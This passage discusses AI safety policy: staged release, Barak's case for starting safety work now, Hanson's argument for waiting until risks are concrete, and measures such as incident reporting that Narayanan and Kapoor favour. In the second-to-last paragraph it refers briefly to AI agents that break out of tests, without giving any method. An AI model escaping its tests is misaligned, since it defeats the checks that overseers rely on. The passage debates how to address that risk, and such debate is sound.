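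Staged release requires someone who can refuse to move to the next stage, as the US Navy and the FDA can. AI companies mostly make this decision themselves. OpenAI did so when it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, but it will be under more pressure to proceed when a rival is about to release something better.

Barak argues for working on safety now because he expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of present ones, so people can develop and test safety methods on today's models. Some of this work also takes a long time to put in place. He notes that using AI to find security holes would be of little use without an existing way to send secure updates to devices.

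The economist Robin Hanson has argued for mostly waiting until AI's risks are concrete, because people usually deal better with a technology's problems once they can see them. The history of boilers gives his view some support. France imposed standards before any boiler had exploded there, but those standards did not make its boilers safer than British ones.

But waiting works only if the first warning leaves enough time to fix the problem before serious harm occurs. Some important fixes in aviation took decades to be widely adopted, while Amodei fears that a far more damaging AI incident could follow the first ones within a year. Some of the risks have also become concrete since Hanson first made his case. His advice and Barak's now both imply working immediately on the problem of agents that break out of tests.

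Some measures make sense whichever view of the window is right. Narayanan and Kapoor favour early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks. They consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that it may be zero, and research could help settle whether it is. Narayanan also thinks it would be better to regulate fully automated AI research than the amount of computing power a company uses. Amodei's proposed waiting period would slow such research.
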